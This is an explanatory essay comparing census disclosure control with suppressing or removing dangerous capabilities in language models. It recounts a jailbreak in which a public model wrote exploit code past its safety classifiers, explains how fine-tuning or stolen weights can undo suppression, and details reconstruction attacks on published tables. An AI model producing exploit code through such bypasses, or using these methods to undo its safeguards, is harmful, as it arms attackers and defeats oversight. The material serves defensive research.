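# Suppressing or removing a model's capabilities, and what census disclosure control teaches about the difference

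## The difference between hiding something and removing it, in published tables and in trained models

Statistical disclosure control is the methods that statistical agencies use to publish figures about a population without revealing facts about individual people or firms. Developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, have a similar but newer problem. They want to offer the public a capable model without making certain dangerous skills available, such as breaking into computer networks. In both fields, a publisher can hide the protected information or skill somewhere in the release, or leave it out. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and statistical agencies took decades to learn how much the difference matters.

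Two models that the AI company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 are a clear case of hiding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. They differ mostly in a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or a few other subjects, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

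The classifiers have a large effect on test scores. On tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in software), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was doing those tasks for it. The classifiers block access to the capability but leave it in the weights, so someone who knew Fable 5 only by these scores could wrongly conclude that it had never learned to hack as well as Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic already planned to give some biology researchers a version with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as again sharing one underlying model, and organisations with a legitimate use can apply for the less restricted version.

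The safeguards held up fairly well, apart from one bypass that caused public alarm. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on both models, three days after launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the bypass, saying that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also concedes that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safeguards.

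### What agencies publish and what they promise

Statistical agencies collect microdata, which are individual records, each for one person, household or firm, and compute all their other outputs from them. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), the standard European guide, distinguishes two kinds of table. In a frequency table, each cell counts people, such as the unemployed in one region. Most census tables are of this kind. In a magnitude table, each cell adds up a quantity, such as the turnover of all the firms in one industry and region. Tables usually include totals as well, and a reader who knows a total and all but one of the cells that add up to it can work out the missing cell.

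Agencies promise to keep individual records secret partly on principle. A 1992 United Nations text calls for such data to be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". Laws and pledges to respondents often bind agencies too. The promise is also practical, because people and firms give good answers when they trust the agency, and an agency that lost this trust would soon have worse data.

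In the handbook's terms, a disclosure happens when someone learns something new about a person or organisation from released data. They might work out whose record they are looking at (identity disclosure) or learn a new fact about someone they can already name (attribute disclosure). Agencies can guard against both by publishing less (withholding or merging cells) or by adding deliberate errors to the figures, but either method makes the table less useful. The only way to eliminate the risk is to publish nothing, so Hundepool and colleagues advise an agency to set the highest risk it will tolerate and release as much as it can within that limit. They also want the agency to write down a disclosure scenario, which sets out what information an intruder might already have and how the intruder would use it to identify somebody, and AI developers need to do the same.

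### What a model learns and what it would mean to delete it

A large language model may have hundreds of billions of weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that turns the text predictor into an assistant or adapts it to some task. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

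A trained model doesn't store each fact in its own row, as a database does. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain that a single fact is spread over many weights, which also help store unrelated facts. A change aimed at one fact can therefore damage others.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of chosen data, or a chosen body of knowledge. For chosen data there is an exact definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part of D whose influence is to go) and A the training procedure. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different weights. Training from scratch on everything except the forget set gives the retrained reference, A(D − F). An unlearning method U starts from the finished model A(D) and tries to reach the same place by a shorter road. It succeeds exactly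 when

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D − F).

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the distributions themselves must match, not just the outputs on a finite list of prompts. If they do, no test of the finished weights could show which of the two methods produced them.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so the retrained reference model usually doesn't exist. A request to remove a capability may also come without a list of documents, and Xu and colleagues point out that the capability may derive from records nobody has identified. A forget set assembled for convenience can miss some of these records. Researchers also call removing a capability "unlearning", though they dispute whether the word fits.

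They largely agree that a refusal is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. Shankar and colleagues rank the possible outcomes by depth. In the shallowest, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. In a deeper one, traces of the material inside the model weaken. In the deepest, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the material, and none of the methods they survey achieves this.

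### A test that works for both

Suppressing a capability stops a model from showing it but leaves what supports it in the weights. After removal, the model gives no more help towards the capability than a model that never learned it from the targeted data. We can tell the two apart, in models and in published tables, by asking what someone could do with the release that they could not do if the publisher had never used the protected material.

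Suppose an agency publishes the turnover of steelmakers in a region with three districts. The north has 25 million and the south 35 million. The east has only one steelmaker, so the agency leaves that cell blank. The regional total is 100 million. The release still contains the confidential figure, because any reader can calculate that 100 − 25 − 35 = 40. The agency could remove the figure by leaving the firm's record out of the total as well. Readers would then be unable to work out the firm's turnover from the table, but the published total would be 60 million, which is 40 million too low for everyone who needs the regional total.

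The test also keeps us from blaming a release for inferences that don't depend on a person's own record. Suppose a census table shows that nearly everyone over 80 in some town owns their home. A reader can now guess that an elderly neighbour there owns hers, and on a strict reading of the handbook's definition that is a disclosure. But the table would hardly change without her record, so her own answers revealed almost nothing. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any published result, is based on the same comparison.

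The natural comparison for a model is the retrained reference, which for Fable 5 would be a model trained without whatever data taught it to attack software at Mythos level. No such model is public, but weaker models can roughly stand in for it. Anthropic in effect used them this way to judge the Amazon bypass. It checked whether models without Mythos-level skill could produce the same results, and they could. That is a reasonable argument about the output of one jailbreak, but it doesn't cover what someone could do with the weights. Anyone who had them could run the model without classifiers and would have something very close to Mythos 5. So even if Fable 5 passes the test for members of the public, who can only type questions, it may fail badly for a thief with a copy of the weights.

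### Three levels of access

Someone with query access can only send questions and read the answers, like the user of a statistical database that returns sums and averages on request. Hundepool and colleagues note that the answers taken together must not let the user work out facts about individuals, so checking each query alone is not enough. With a model, a user who finds the right prompt can get past filters and trained refusals. The owner can respond, though. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, and it had a fix for the Amazon technique within weeks. Before launch, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

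Suppression offers less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model at home without the developer's external classifiers, inspect its internals, edit it and fine-tune it. Trained refusals and shallow unlearning last only until someone finds a way to undo them, which is possible in principle because the suppressed capability is still in the model. The developer can't see any of this happening or recall the files. Similarly, a statistical agency can't see what readers do with a published table or recall it, and they can combine its numbers with one another for as long as they like.

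At the third level, the attacker also has relevant outside data. For tables, this is often a file of names, ages and addresses. Reconstruction, which computes hidden records from published figures, yields records without names, but matching them to such a file may supply the names, as the US Census Bureau found when it attacked its own 2010 tables. For models, the outside data are textbooks, papers and code on the missing subject, which the attacker uses to fine-tune the model. Even true removal cannot prevent this, because anyone could teach the retrained reference model the same way. The useful comparison is therefore how much data or compute each model needs to reach a stated level of the capability. If a hundred documents restore a skill that the retrained reference would have needed a hundred thousand to learn, the skill was never fully removed.

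| What the person has | In statistics | With a model | What fails in principle | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A database that answers requests for sums and averages | A hosted model such as Fable 5 | Filters, refusals and rules that check one query at a time | Removal, and filters that the owner keeps repairing |
| Open weights, or the full set of tables | Published tables | Downloaded weights | All suppression of a capability; blank cells that the totals give away | Removal, and errors large enough to drown out a single record |
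| The same plus relevant outside data | Tables and a list of names | Weights and texts on the missing subject | The anonymity of reconstructed records; removal as an absolute barrier | Removal as a matter of cost, up to what the retrained reference would need; large enough errors in tables |

Shankar and colleagues grade attackers differently, mainly by how much the attackers know about the model. They put relearning from small outside datasets in their middle grade, below full access to the weights. Treating outside data separately makes it easier to tell whether an attacker is restoring an old skill or teaching a new one. These are all limits in principle, and a safeguard that takes a team of experts several months to beat is still well worth having, particularly if the owner can detect the attempts.

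### Where the comparison may fail

A census record is a discrete fact that belongs to a household, and the agency knows which row it is in. A model's ability to break into a network has no obvious equivalent of that row. If the ability grew out of millions of ordinary documents about programming, there may be no definite model that "never used the protected material", only one that cannot program. Even proof that no single document had left a trace in the weights might not show whether the model still had the skill, because no single document contains it. The answers a household gave in confidence may exist nowhere else, but anyone can study software flaws from public sources, so a developer may be able to promise only that the capability will be difficult to rebuild. It is also unclear to whom the developer would owe that promise, since the victims of a cyberattack may have no connection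 to the training data.

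## Withheld cells and added noise in published tables, and how both were undone

Cell suppression, the oldest way to protect a table of business figures, withholds chosen entries. In *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, Cox (2009) described the method as still popular. Statistics Norway updated its cell suppression software, *Tabular Data Suppression using Gaussian Elimination*, in February 2026.

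An agency starts with primary cell suppression, withholding any cell that would by itself reveal too much about someone. For tables that count people, agencies usually apply a threshold rule, which withholds any count below a set minimum, often three or five. In *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018) give a simple example of the risk with small groups. If an agency reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35, either of them can work out the other's age.

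A threshold isn't enough for magnitude tables, because one firm may account for nearly all of a cell's total. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a cell if its largest few contributors make up more than a set share of the total. Suppose four firms have turnovers of 100, 40, 5 and 3 million, for a total of 148 million. The top two make up about 95%, so the agency would withhold the cell if the limit for two firms were 90%.

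The p-percent rule asks instead what the second-largest firm could learn about the largest. It can subtract its own 40 from 148 to get 108, which is only 8% above its rival's true turnover. If the agency has set p at 10%, that is too close, and it withholds the cell. With the contributions in descending order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the agency withholds the cell when

x₃ + x₄ + … < p × x₁.

Cox notes that if a cell protects the largest firm from the second-largest, it also protects every other firm in the cell. A stricter version, the p/q rule, assumes that rivals can already estimate each other's figures to within q percent, and replaces p with p/q.

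### Why one blank cell leads to others

Suppose that an agency counts the people who receive a disability benefit in three villages, and withholds any count below six.

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North village | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Middle village | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| South village | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 50 | 45 | 150 |

Only the 5 is small enough to withhold. But anyone can recover it from its row, since 40 − 20 − 15 = 5, or from its column, since 50 − 30 − 15 = 5. The agency therefore has to withhold other cells that would be harmless to publish on their own, which is called complementary suppression. Withholding the 20 blocks the subtraction along the row, and withholding the 30 blocks the one down the column. But a reader can still recover the 20 from its own column (55 − 10 − 25) and then the 5 from its row. The agency therefore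 has to withhold the 10 as well, for a total of four withheld counts to protect one.

If x stands for the missing 5, the row and column totals require the 20 to equal 25 − x, the 30 to equal 35 − x, and the 10 to equal 5 + x. No count can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 25. How well this range protects the count depends on what the reader already knows. A local doctor might know of at least 18 people under 40 in the north village who receive the benefit. Then 25 − x is at least 18, so x is at most 7.

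Even without local knowledge, a reader who knows the agency's rule can narrow the range. The agency would have left these cells blank only if at least one of the four was below six. That is true when x is between 0 and 5 or between 20 and 25, so 12 of the 26 possible values remain. Minami and Abe (*Algorithms*, 2019) found that every deterministic method of choosing which cells to withhold has this kind of weakness. Someone who knows the method can try it on each table that fits the published totals and rule out those that produce a different pattern of blanks.

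### Checking a pattern before publication

To audit a pattern of blanks, an agency computes the lowest and highest value that each sensitive cell could have, given everything it plans to publish, and checks that the range is wide enough. It does this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints such as "these three cells add up to 40". For the cell with four firms, the p-percent rule requires a margin of 2 million, because x₃ + x₄ is 8 million and the rule requires 10 million. The range a reader can compute for the total must therefore include everything from 146 million to 150 million.

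Given a list of what an intruder knows, the audit covers every deduction the intruder could make from the totals, including ones the agency never thought of. A developer who has tried to remove a capability from a language model has no equivalent calculation, and testing the model covers only the attacks that somebody tries.

Finding a good pattern is much harder than auditing one. The agency wants to lose as little information as possible, by whatever measure it chooses, such as the number of blanks or the sum of the withheld values. For each sensitive cell there must be two alternative tables with the same published figures, one in which the cell is higher by the required margin and one in which it is lower. Each cell is either published or not, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every cell. Cox says that direct methods can fail on anything but small problems, and that research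 has turned to specialised techniques for larger ones. Many organisations were still choosing cells by hand in 2009, or with software that imitated the hand method. Cox made up this table to show how that can go wrong:

| | | | | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | blank | 9 | 20 |
| 6 | blank | blank | 6 | 20 |
| blank | 5 | 5 | blank | 15 |
| blank | 5 | 6 | blank | 25 |
| **18** | **21** | **18** | **23** | **80** |

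Every blank has at least one other blank in its row and in its column, so nobody can recover a cell by a single subtraction. But the blanks in the top two rows add up to 11 + 8 = 19, and the blanks in the second and third columns add up to 11 + 7 = 18. The two sets contain the same cells, except that the first also includes the top left corner, so that cell must be 1, a disclosure that a linear-programming audit would have detected.

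A table can also pass the audit and still be unsafe, because the audit covers only the knowledge the agency thought to include. Complementary cells are not usually sensitive, so similar figures may appear in earlier years' tables, as Cox points out. In the village table, a good estimate of any one of the four blanks gives good estimates of the other three. Dandekar (2007), in *Statistical disclosure control of sensitive tabular data by complementary cell suppression*, also warned against reading too much into these audits, at a time when many people thought linear programming methods gave the best protection.

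Skilled users can compute the possible range of each blank for themselves, so some people suggested that agencies publish the ranges for everyone. Cox found that doing so can reveal the true counts. Suppose the agency assumes that readers can already guess each village count to within 50%, and works out the ranges accordingly. The 5 can then move by at most 2.5 in either direction, and since the four blanks move together, the others have the same limit. The agency would publish 2.5 to 7.5, 17.5 to 22.5, 7.5 to 12.5 and 27.5 to 32.5, and the midpoints of these ranges are the true counts of 5, 20, 10 and 30. Cox proved that this happens in a table of any structure whenever the assumed prior knowledge is symmetric around the true values.

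Real publications often include averages and medians too, which give an intruder more information. Garfinkel and colleagues invented a block of seven people and a table of statistics about them. The table left out every statistic based on one or two people, plus some others so that the missing values couldn't be worked out by subtraction. They wrote the remaining statistics as constraints, such as "the seven ages add up to 266", and added the fact that ages are whole numbers. Some of the blanks also helped, since a blank suggested a group of no more than two. A free solver took under a tenth of a second to find the age, sex, race and marital status of all seven people, and no other solution fitted the constraints.

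Withholding one more row of the table left two possible solutions. Withholding the separate statistics for men and women instead left eight, but four of the seven people appeared in all of them. An intruder could be sure of those four without knowing which solution was right.

### Filling in the blanks in American business data

County Business Patterns, a US Census Bureau publication, gives employment by county for around 1,000 industries. Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, found that the Bureau had withheld 55 to 70% of the most detailed county figures, depending on the year. It replaced each one with a range, such as 0 to 19 or 20 to 99 employees. Counties add up to states and states to the nation, and detailed industries add up to broader ones, so each withheld figure is part of several totals.

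Some withheld cells are easy to narrow down by subtraction. In 2010, Autauga County in Alabama had 33 employees in the sector that covers farming and forestry, of whom 27 worked in forestry and logging. For the only other branch of the sector in the county, the Bureau withheld the number and gave only a range of 0 to 19. Subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. The Bureau had by then begun to add small random errors to the figures it published, which makes the answer less certain, but it must still lie between about 4.7 and 7.3.

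Eckert and colleagues put all the sums for a year into one linear program with 5 to 7 million unknowns. They solved for values that satisfied every constraint while staying as close as possible to the middle of the Bureau's ranges. Each year took about 20 minutes on a university computing cluster. In 14 of the 40 years the published figures contradicted one another, so the program also computed the smallest corrections that would make them consistent. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, had earlier filled in the same publication using a slower method that satisfied the constraints only approximately.

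Without the confidential figures, nobody outside the Bureau can say how many of Eckert and colleagues' estimates are close enough to count as disclosures. The economists wanted a complete dataset, and they stress that their figures may not be the true ones. Most of their estimates are at the midpoint of the Bureau's range, which suggests that the sums often did little to narrow the value. The Autauga case does show that withheld figures could sometimes be worked out from the release. From 2017 the Bureau left out any cell with fewer than three establishments. Users can no longer tell whether an industry missing from a county's table is absent from the county or has only one or two establishments there, and the method of Eckert and colleagues no longer works directly.

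### How accurate answers give away secrets

An agency can also publish every cell with random errors, known as noise, instead of leaving some blank. It can add the noise to the results or to the underlying records, as the Census Bureau did in 2010 when it swapped some households between areas. Noise defeats simple subtraction because the difference between two slightly wrong numbers is also wrong. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not protect the records if a database answers too many questions.

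Suppose each person in a dataset has a secret value, 1 or 0, such as whether they have a certain disease. An attacker names groups of people and asks how many in each group have a 1, and every answer is wrong by at most E. Dinur and Nissim showed that if the attacker asks about every possible group, any list of secrets that fits all the answers is wrong about at most 4E people. With 100 people and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 80 of the secrets right.

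The proof starts with a guess that fits all the answers. Consider the people whose secret is 1 but whom the guess gives a 0, and suppose there are m of them. The attacker has asked about every group, including this one. Its true count is m, and its count under the guess is 0. The reported answer is within E of both numbers, so m is at most 2E. By the same argument, the guess wrongly gives a 1 to at most 2E people, so it makes at most 4E mistakes in total. The attacker doesn't need to know which group would reveal a bad guess, because the answers cover all of them.

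Wrong answers can still reveal the true values. In a small example, Ann and Ben each have a 1, and Carol and Dev each have a 0. The attacker knows only that each answer is off by at most 1.

| Group | True count | Answer | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carol | 2 | 3 | At least two have a 1 |
| Ann, Ben, Dev | 2 | 3 | At least two have a 1 |
| Ann, Carol, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most one has a 1 |
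| Ben, Carol, Dev | 1 | 0 | At most one has a 1 |

If Ann had a 0, Ben and Carol would both need a 1 to satisfy the top row, but that would violate the bottom row. The same reasoning rules out a 0 for Ben. So Ann and Ben both have a 1, which leaves only 0 for Carol and Dev. Only one set of secrets fits the four answers, even though all four were wrong. The attacker was lucky, because some other errors would have left several possibilities. The theorem gives no guarantee for a group this small with errors this large.

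Asking about every group is also impractical, since 100 people form about 10³⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's other result avoids this problem when the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of people. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that the attacker can then pick groups at random and needs only a number of queries proportional to n. The number of people the attacker gets wrong is at most a constant times the square of the largest error. With 10,000 people, √n is 100, so if the errors were no larger than 10, the attacker would be wrong about at most a constant times 100 people.

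Suppose a guess is wrong about d people. A random group contains about half of them, and each one throws the guess's predicted count off by one, up or down. These errors partly cancel, like heads and tails in a run of coin tosses, but they typically leave a gap of about √d/2 or more. A query rules out the guess if the gap exceeds 2E, so if √d is many times larger than E, each query has a fair chance of ruling it out. There are 2ⁿ possible guesses, but the chance that a bad one remains shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, so a fixed multiple of n queries is enough to rule out all the bad ones. Only guesses with d no larger than about E² remain.

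The attacker can also use linear programming to find values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, then round each to the nearer of 0 and 1, which avoids checking the guesses one by one. A longer version of the same argument shows that this works.

Errors of around √n can prevent near-complete reconstruction. Suppose a database answered every question from the same random half of its records and doubled the result. Its errors would be around √n or somewhat larger, and an attacker could not reliably get more than about three quarters of the secrets right, because half of them never entered the answers. But Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out that this would not protect people, because the answers could reveal everything about the half that was used. Preventing reconstruction is therefore weaker than protecting privacy. They also note that some kinds of question, including simple histograms,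 allow strong protection with errors far below √n.

### Attacks on working systems

One practical doubt about the theorem was that real databases don't let users pick arbitrary groups of named people. Users query by attributes, such as age or district, and the system can refuse suspicious queries. Diffix, a system sold by the company Aircloak, was a good test of this doubt. It stood between analysts and a confidential database, added a little noise to each count, and allowed unlimited queries. Aircloak advertised that the French data protection authority had judged Diffix to meet European standards for anonymity.

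Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix as part of Aircloak's bug bounty programme. They used a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. Diffix adds more noise when a query has more conditions, so listing the members of a random group would have made the answers too noisy to use. Cohen and Nissim instead selected groups by doing arithmetic on the client numbers. One query picked out clients for whom a certain digit of (2 × client number)^0.7 was divisible by 5. This rule is unrelated to the loans, so the group is effectively random, and the query needs only one condition.

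They asked 3,500 such questions about each of four ranges of client numbers. Each range held between 73 and 142 loans, so the square root of the number of loans was between 8.5 and 12, well above the noise's standard deviation of 4. A linear program that minimised the total disagreement with the answers recovered every loan's status in all four ranges.

The attack required a full list of the client numbers in the range. In a simulation, though, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to identify which of 100 possible client numbers were in the table. They found 11 of the 12 that were there, with no false positives. In other simulations, with 100 records and 2,550 queries, more noise reduced the attack's average accuracy to below 99% at a standard deviation of 5 and below 95% at 7.

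In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) defeated Diffix in a different way, using the noise itself as a clue. If a system draws fresh noise for each answer, a user can repeat a question and average away the noise. Diffix prevents this with what its designers call sticky noise, which gives a repeated question exactly the same answer. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes two layers of noise for each condition in a query, one that depends only on the condition and another that also depends on which people match the whole query.

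Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Bob has HIV, and knows enough about him, such as his age and postcode, to single him out. The attacker first counts the people without HIV who match Bob on everything else known about him, whatever their age. The attacker then repeats the query but excludes people of Bob's age. The two groups are identical if Bob has HIV; otherwise, the first group has one extra person, Bob.

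Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the noise layers that depend only on the shared conditions. If the two groups are identical, the layers that depend on the people in them cancel too, leaving only the noise from the extra condition, which has a variance of 2. If the groups differ because of Bob, those layers don't cancel, and with five known attributes the variance is 12. The attacker repeats the subtraction with Bob's other attributes in place of age and checks which variance fits the results better.

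A refined version of the attack adds dummy conditions to get fresh noise for effectively the same question. On four real datasets, it inferred the secret attribute of at least 93% of the people, with 93 to 97% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. Another variant needed at most 32 queries per person but could target only 55% of people. A cap on queries would therefore have done little to stop the attack.

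Aircloak fixed the weaknesses that its bounty programme uncovered. A different team broke into a later version in a new round in 2020, according to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, and the company has since fixed those problems too. The later design described in *Diffix Elm* (2022) no longer lets the attacker choose who goes into a count. The linear-programming attack still applies if the table has a column of highly random text, such as identification codes, whose values the attacker knows.

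The Australian Bureau of Statistics provides TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from the national census. It adds noise within a fixed range, reports very small counts as zero, and always gives the same group of people the same noise. In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) got around this consistent noise by asking about different groups that add up to the same population. To find how many people live in a suburb, the attacker divides them into two sets of age bands, asks for the count of each set, and adds the two answers, then repeats this with different divisions. Twelve age bands allow 2,047 divisions. The true sum is always the same but each division brings fresh noise, so averaging the sums reduces the noise.

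If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 200 divisions cuts this to 2/√200, or about 0.14, so the average has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of rounding to the wrong number. To find the count for a single age, the attacker estimates the total for a group that includes that age, then for the same group without it, and subtracts. This works even for small counts that the tool shows as zero, including counts of one, which are especially useful for identifying somebody.

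For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on synthetic data instead of the real census, using an interface to the same algorithm. With 200 divisions per value, they recovered all 107 counts in a column, including six that the system had hidden. On a public extract of US census records, with noise of up to 5 in either direction, 250 divisions per value recovered 93% of the counts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It planned to cap the number of queries per user, give unregistered users only coarse data, and monitor the logs. Asghar and Kaafar doubted that these measures would be enough. Nobody knows what cap would be safe with noise of a fixed size, and an attacker's queries can look like ordinary research.

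### What the attacks refute

Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, argue that a technique has failed if an attack recovers nearly everyone's secret from any data the technique is supposed to protect. By that standard, the promise of unlimited answers with small errors failed in these cases, but they don't show that noise can't work. The noise in TableBuilder and the noise Cohen and Nissim faced were both too small for the number of answers available. Gadotti and colleagues succeeded because much of Diffix's noise cancelled between related queries, and the remaining noise depended on who was in the group.

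Asghar and Kaafar calculated how much noise would stop their own attack. Averaging t answers shrinks the noise by a factor of about √t, so the noise in each answer has to grow in proportion to √t. To leave the attacker's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 after 400 answers, each answer would need noise with a standard deviation of 10. After 40,000 answers, it would need 100. Differential privacy provides a systematic way to match the noise to the number of answers, but the noise still has to grow. An error of 100 would make a count of 40 people in a village useless, so an agency that wants its figures to be both safe and useful has to limit how many it publishes.

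## The reconstruction of the 2010 US Census and the dispute over it

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from its 2010 census, nearly 500 for each of the 309 million people it counted. Most of the tables go down to census blocks, the smallest areas for which the Bureau publishes figures. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, some only one and others more than a thousand. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, used a small part of these tables to rebuild individual records. The Bureau cited the attack's early results when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Several researchers outside the Bureau thought the attack proved little, and the two sides have argued about it since.

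### Why the Bureau thought the tables were safe

The Census Bureau withheld no cells from the 2010 tables. It relied mainly on record swapping, in which it paired each household in a sample with a similar household in a nearby area and exchanged their records. Paired households had the same numbers of adults and children, so swapping didn't change each block's population. The Bureau targeted households that stood out and kept the swap rate secret. It also grouped ages in most block tables and used partly artificial data for people in institutions and other group housing.

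After swapping, 96.4% of records still matched the original responses on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74% did.

For the rest, the Bureau relied on adding records up into totals. It was much stricter when it released a sample of individual records from the same swapped file. That sample covered a tenth of the population, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and showed no category with fewer than 10,000 members nationwide. The main tables had no such minimums and could describe a single person. Abowd and colleagues point out that standard textbooks also recommended separate rules for tables and records. But anyone who can turn the tables back into records gets a file that breaks the rules for releasing records, because it covers the whole population and places each person in a block.

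### From tables to records

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Some count the residents of each block by various combinations of sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. Others give single years of age, but only for census tracts, which are made up of many blocks.

The attack treats the number of people of each possible type in a block as an unknown. Let N(s, a, r, h) be the number of residents with sex s, age a, race r (one of 63 categories) and Hispanic origin h (yes or no). If a table shows four women aged 30 to 34, then

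Σ N(female, a, r, h) = 4,

where the sum runs over ages 30 to 34 and all values of r and h. Every other published figure gives a similar equation. Since the unknowns must be whole numbers, this is an integer program, which is usually harder to solve than an ordinary linear program. For each tract, commercial software searched for any set of whole numbers that satisfied all the equations, without trying to judge which solution was most plausible. If the solution had two people of some type, the team wrote two records. It also ran a second version, block by block, without the tract tables.

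One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that 12 were Black, four were White and none were Hispanic. They also show three women aged 55 to 59, and separate tables for each race show that one of them was White and two were Black. Everyone else's race can be found the same way, so only one set of 16 records fits the tables, apart from exact ages within each age group. The only man aged 67 to 69 was White, so anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived there can find out what race the census file gives for him.

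The attack recovers the file as it stood after swapping. If the Bureau had swapped this man's household with another, the record would describe somebody else, and the attackers could not tell from the equations. But the Bureau added no noise to the counts it made from the swapped file, so the attackers' task was easier than the one in Dinur and Nissim's theorem, where every answer could be slightly wrong.

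### How far two solutions can differ

More than one reconstruction may fit the tables equally well, so Abowd and colleagues measured solution variability, the largest share of records on which two valid reconstructions can differ. Suppose a block of ten people includes two of mixed race, a woman of 32 and a man of 45. The tables show that one is White and Asian and the other is White and Black, but they give ages only for mixed-race people as a whole, so an attacker can't tell which is which. Two reconstructions fit, and they differ on two of the ten records, so the solution variability is 20%.

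To bound this figure, the team solved another integer program to find solutions as different as possible. The calculation needs only the published tables, so an outsider could do it. Solution variability was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. These blocks average 22 residents, compared with 114 in the rest. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

These results use 38 age groups: single years up to 21, then mostly groups of two to five years. The block tables give the exact number of males and females in each group, so only race and Hispanic origin can vary. Compared with the original responses, before swapping, 91.9% of reconstructed records were correct by age group but only 46.6% by exact age.

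When the team left out two of the tables on race, the share of blocks with a single solution fell from 70% to 65%, and the number of people in such blocks fell by 14.3 million. The full attack used only about 5 billion of the 150 billion published figures, so an attack that used more of them would probably determine more records.

### Putting names to the records

To identify the people in the reconstructed records, Abowd and colleagues tried two lists of names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. The first combined files that the Bureau had bought from four data companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. To represent a much better-informed attacker, the team took the second list from the census responses themselves, leaving out race and Hispanic origin.

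The team linked each person on a list to a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age or age group, using each record only once. It then took the person's race and Hispanic origin from that record and checked them against the original response. With the better list, 78% of the 268 million links gave the right answer. But guessing the most common combination of race and Hispanic origin in each block would have been right 77% of the time. With the commercial list, guessing would have been right 46% of the time, compared with 41% for the attack. Most people have the same race and ethnicity as most of their neighbours, so success rates for the whole population can't show whether the attack exposed anyone's answers.

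The leave-one-out baseline deals with this problem by measuring what an attacker could infer about a person if the Bureau had published the same tables without that person's record. Without the White man's record, the tables for the Alabama block would show no man aged 67 to 69, so the attacker would have nothing to link him to. A guess based on his 15 neighbours, 12 of them Black, would get his race wrong, so the attacker can get it right only because he is in the data.

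Redoing the swapping, the tables and the attack without each person in turn would take far too much computing, so the team approximated the baseline with two simple guessing methods. One always chose the most common combination in the block, and the other chose at random in proportion to how common each combination was. The team then looked at the 3.4 million people for whom such guesses usually fail. Each of them lacked the most common combination in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with a single solution.

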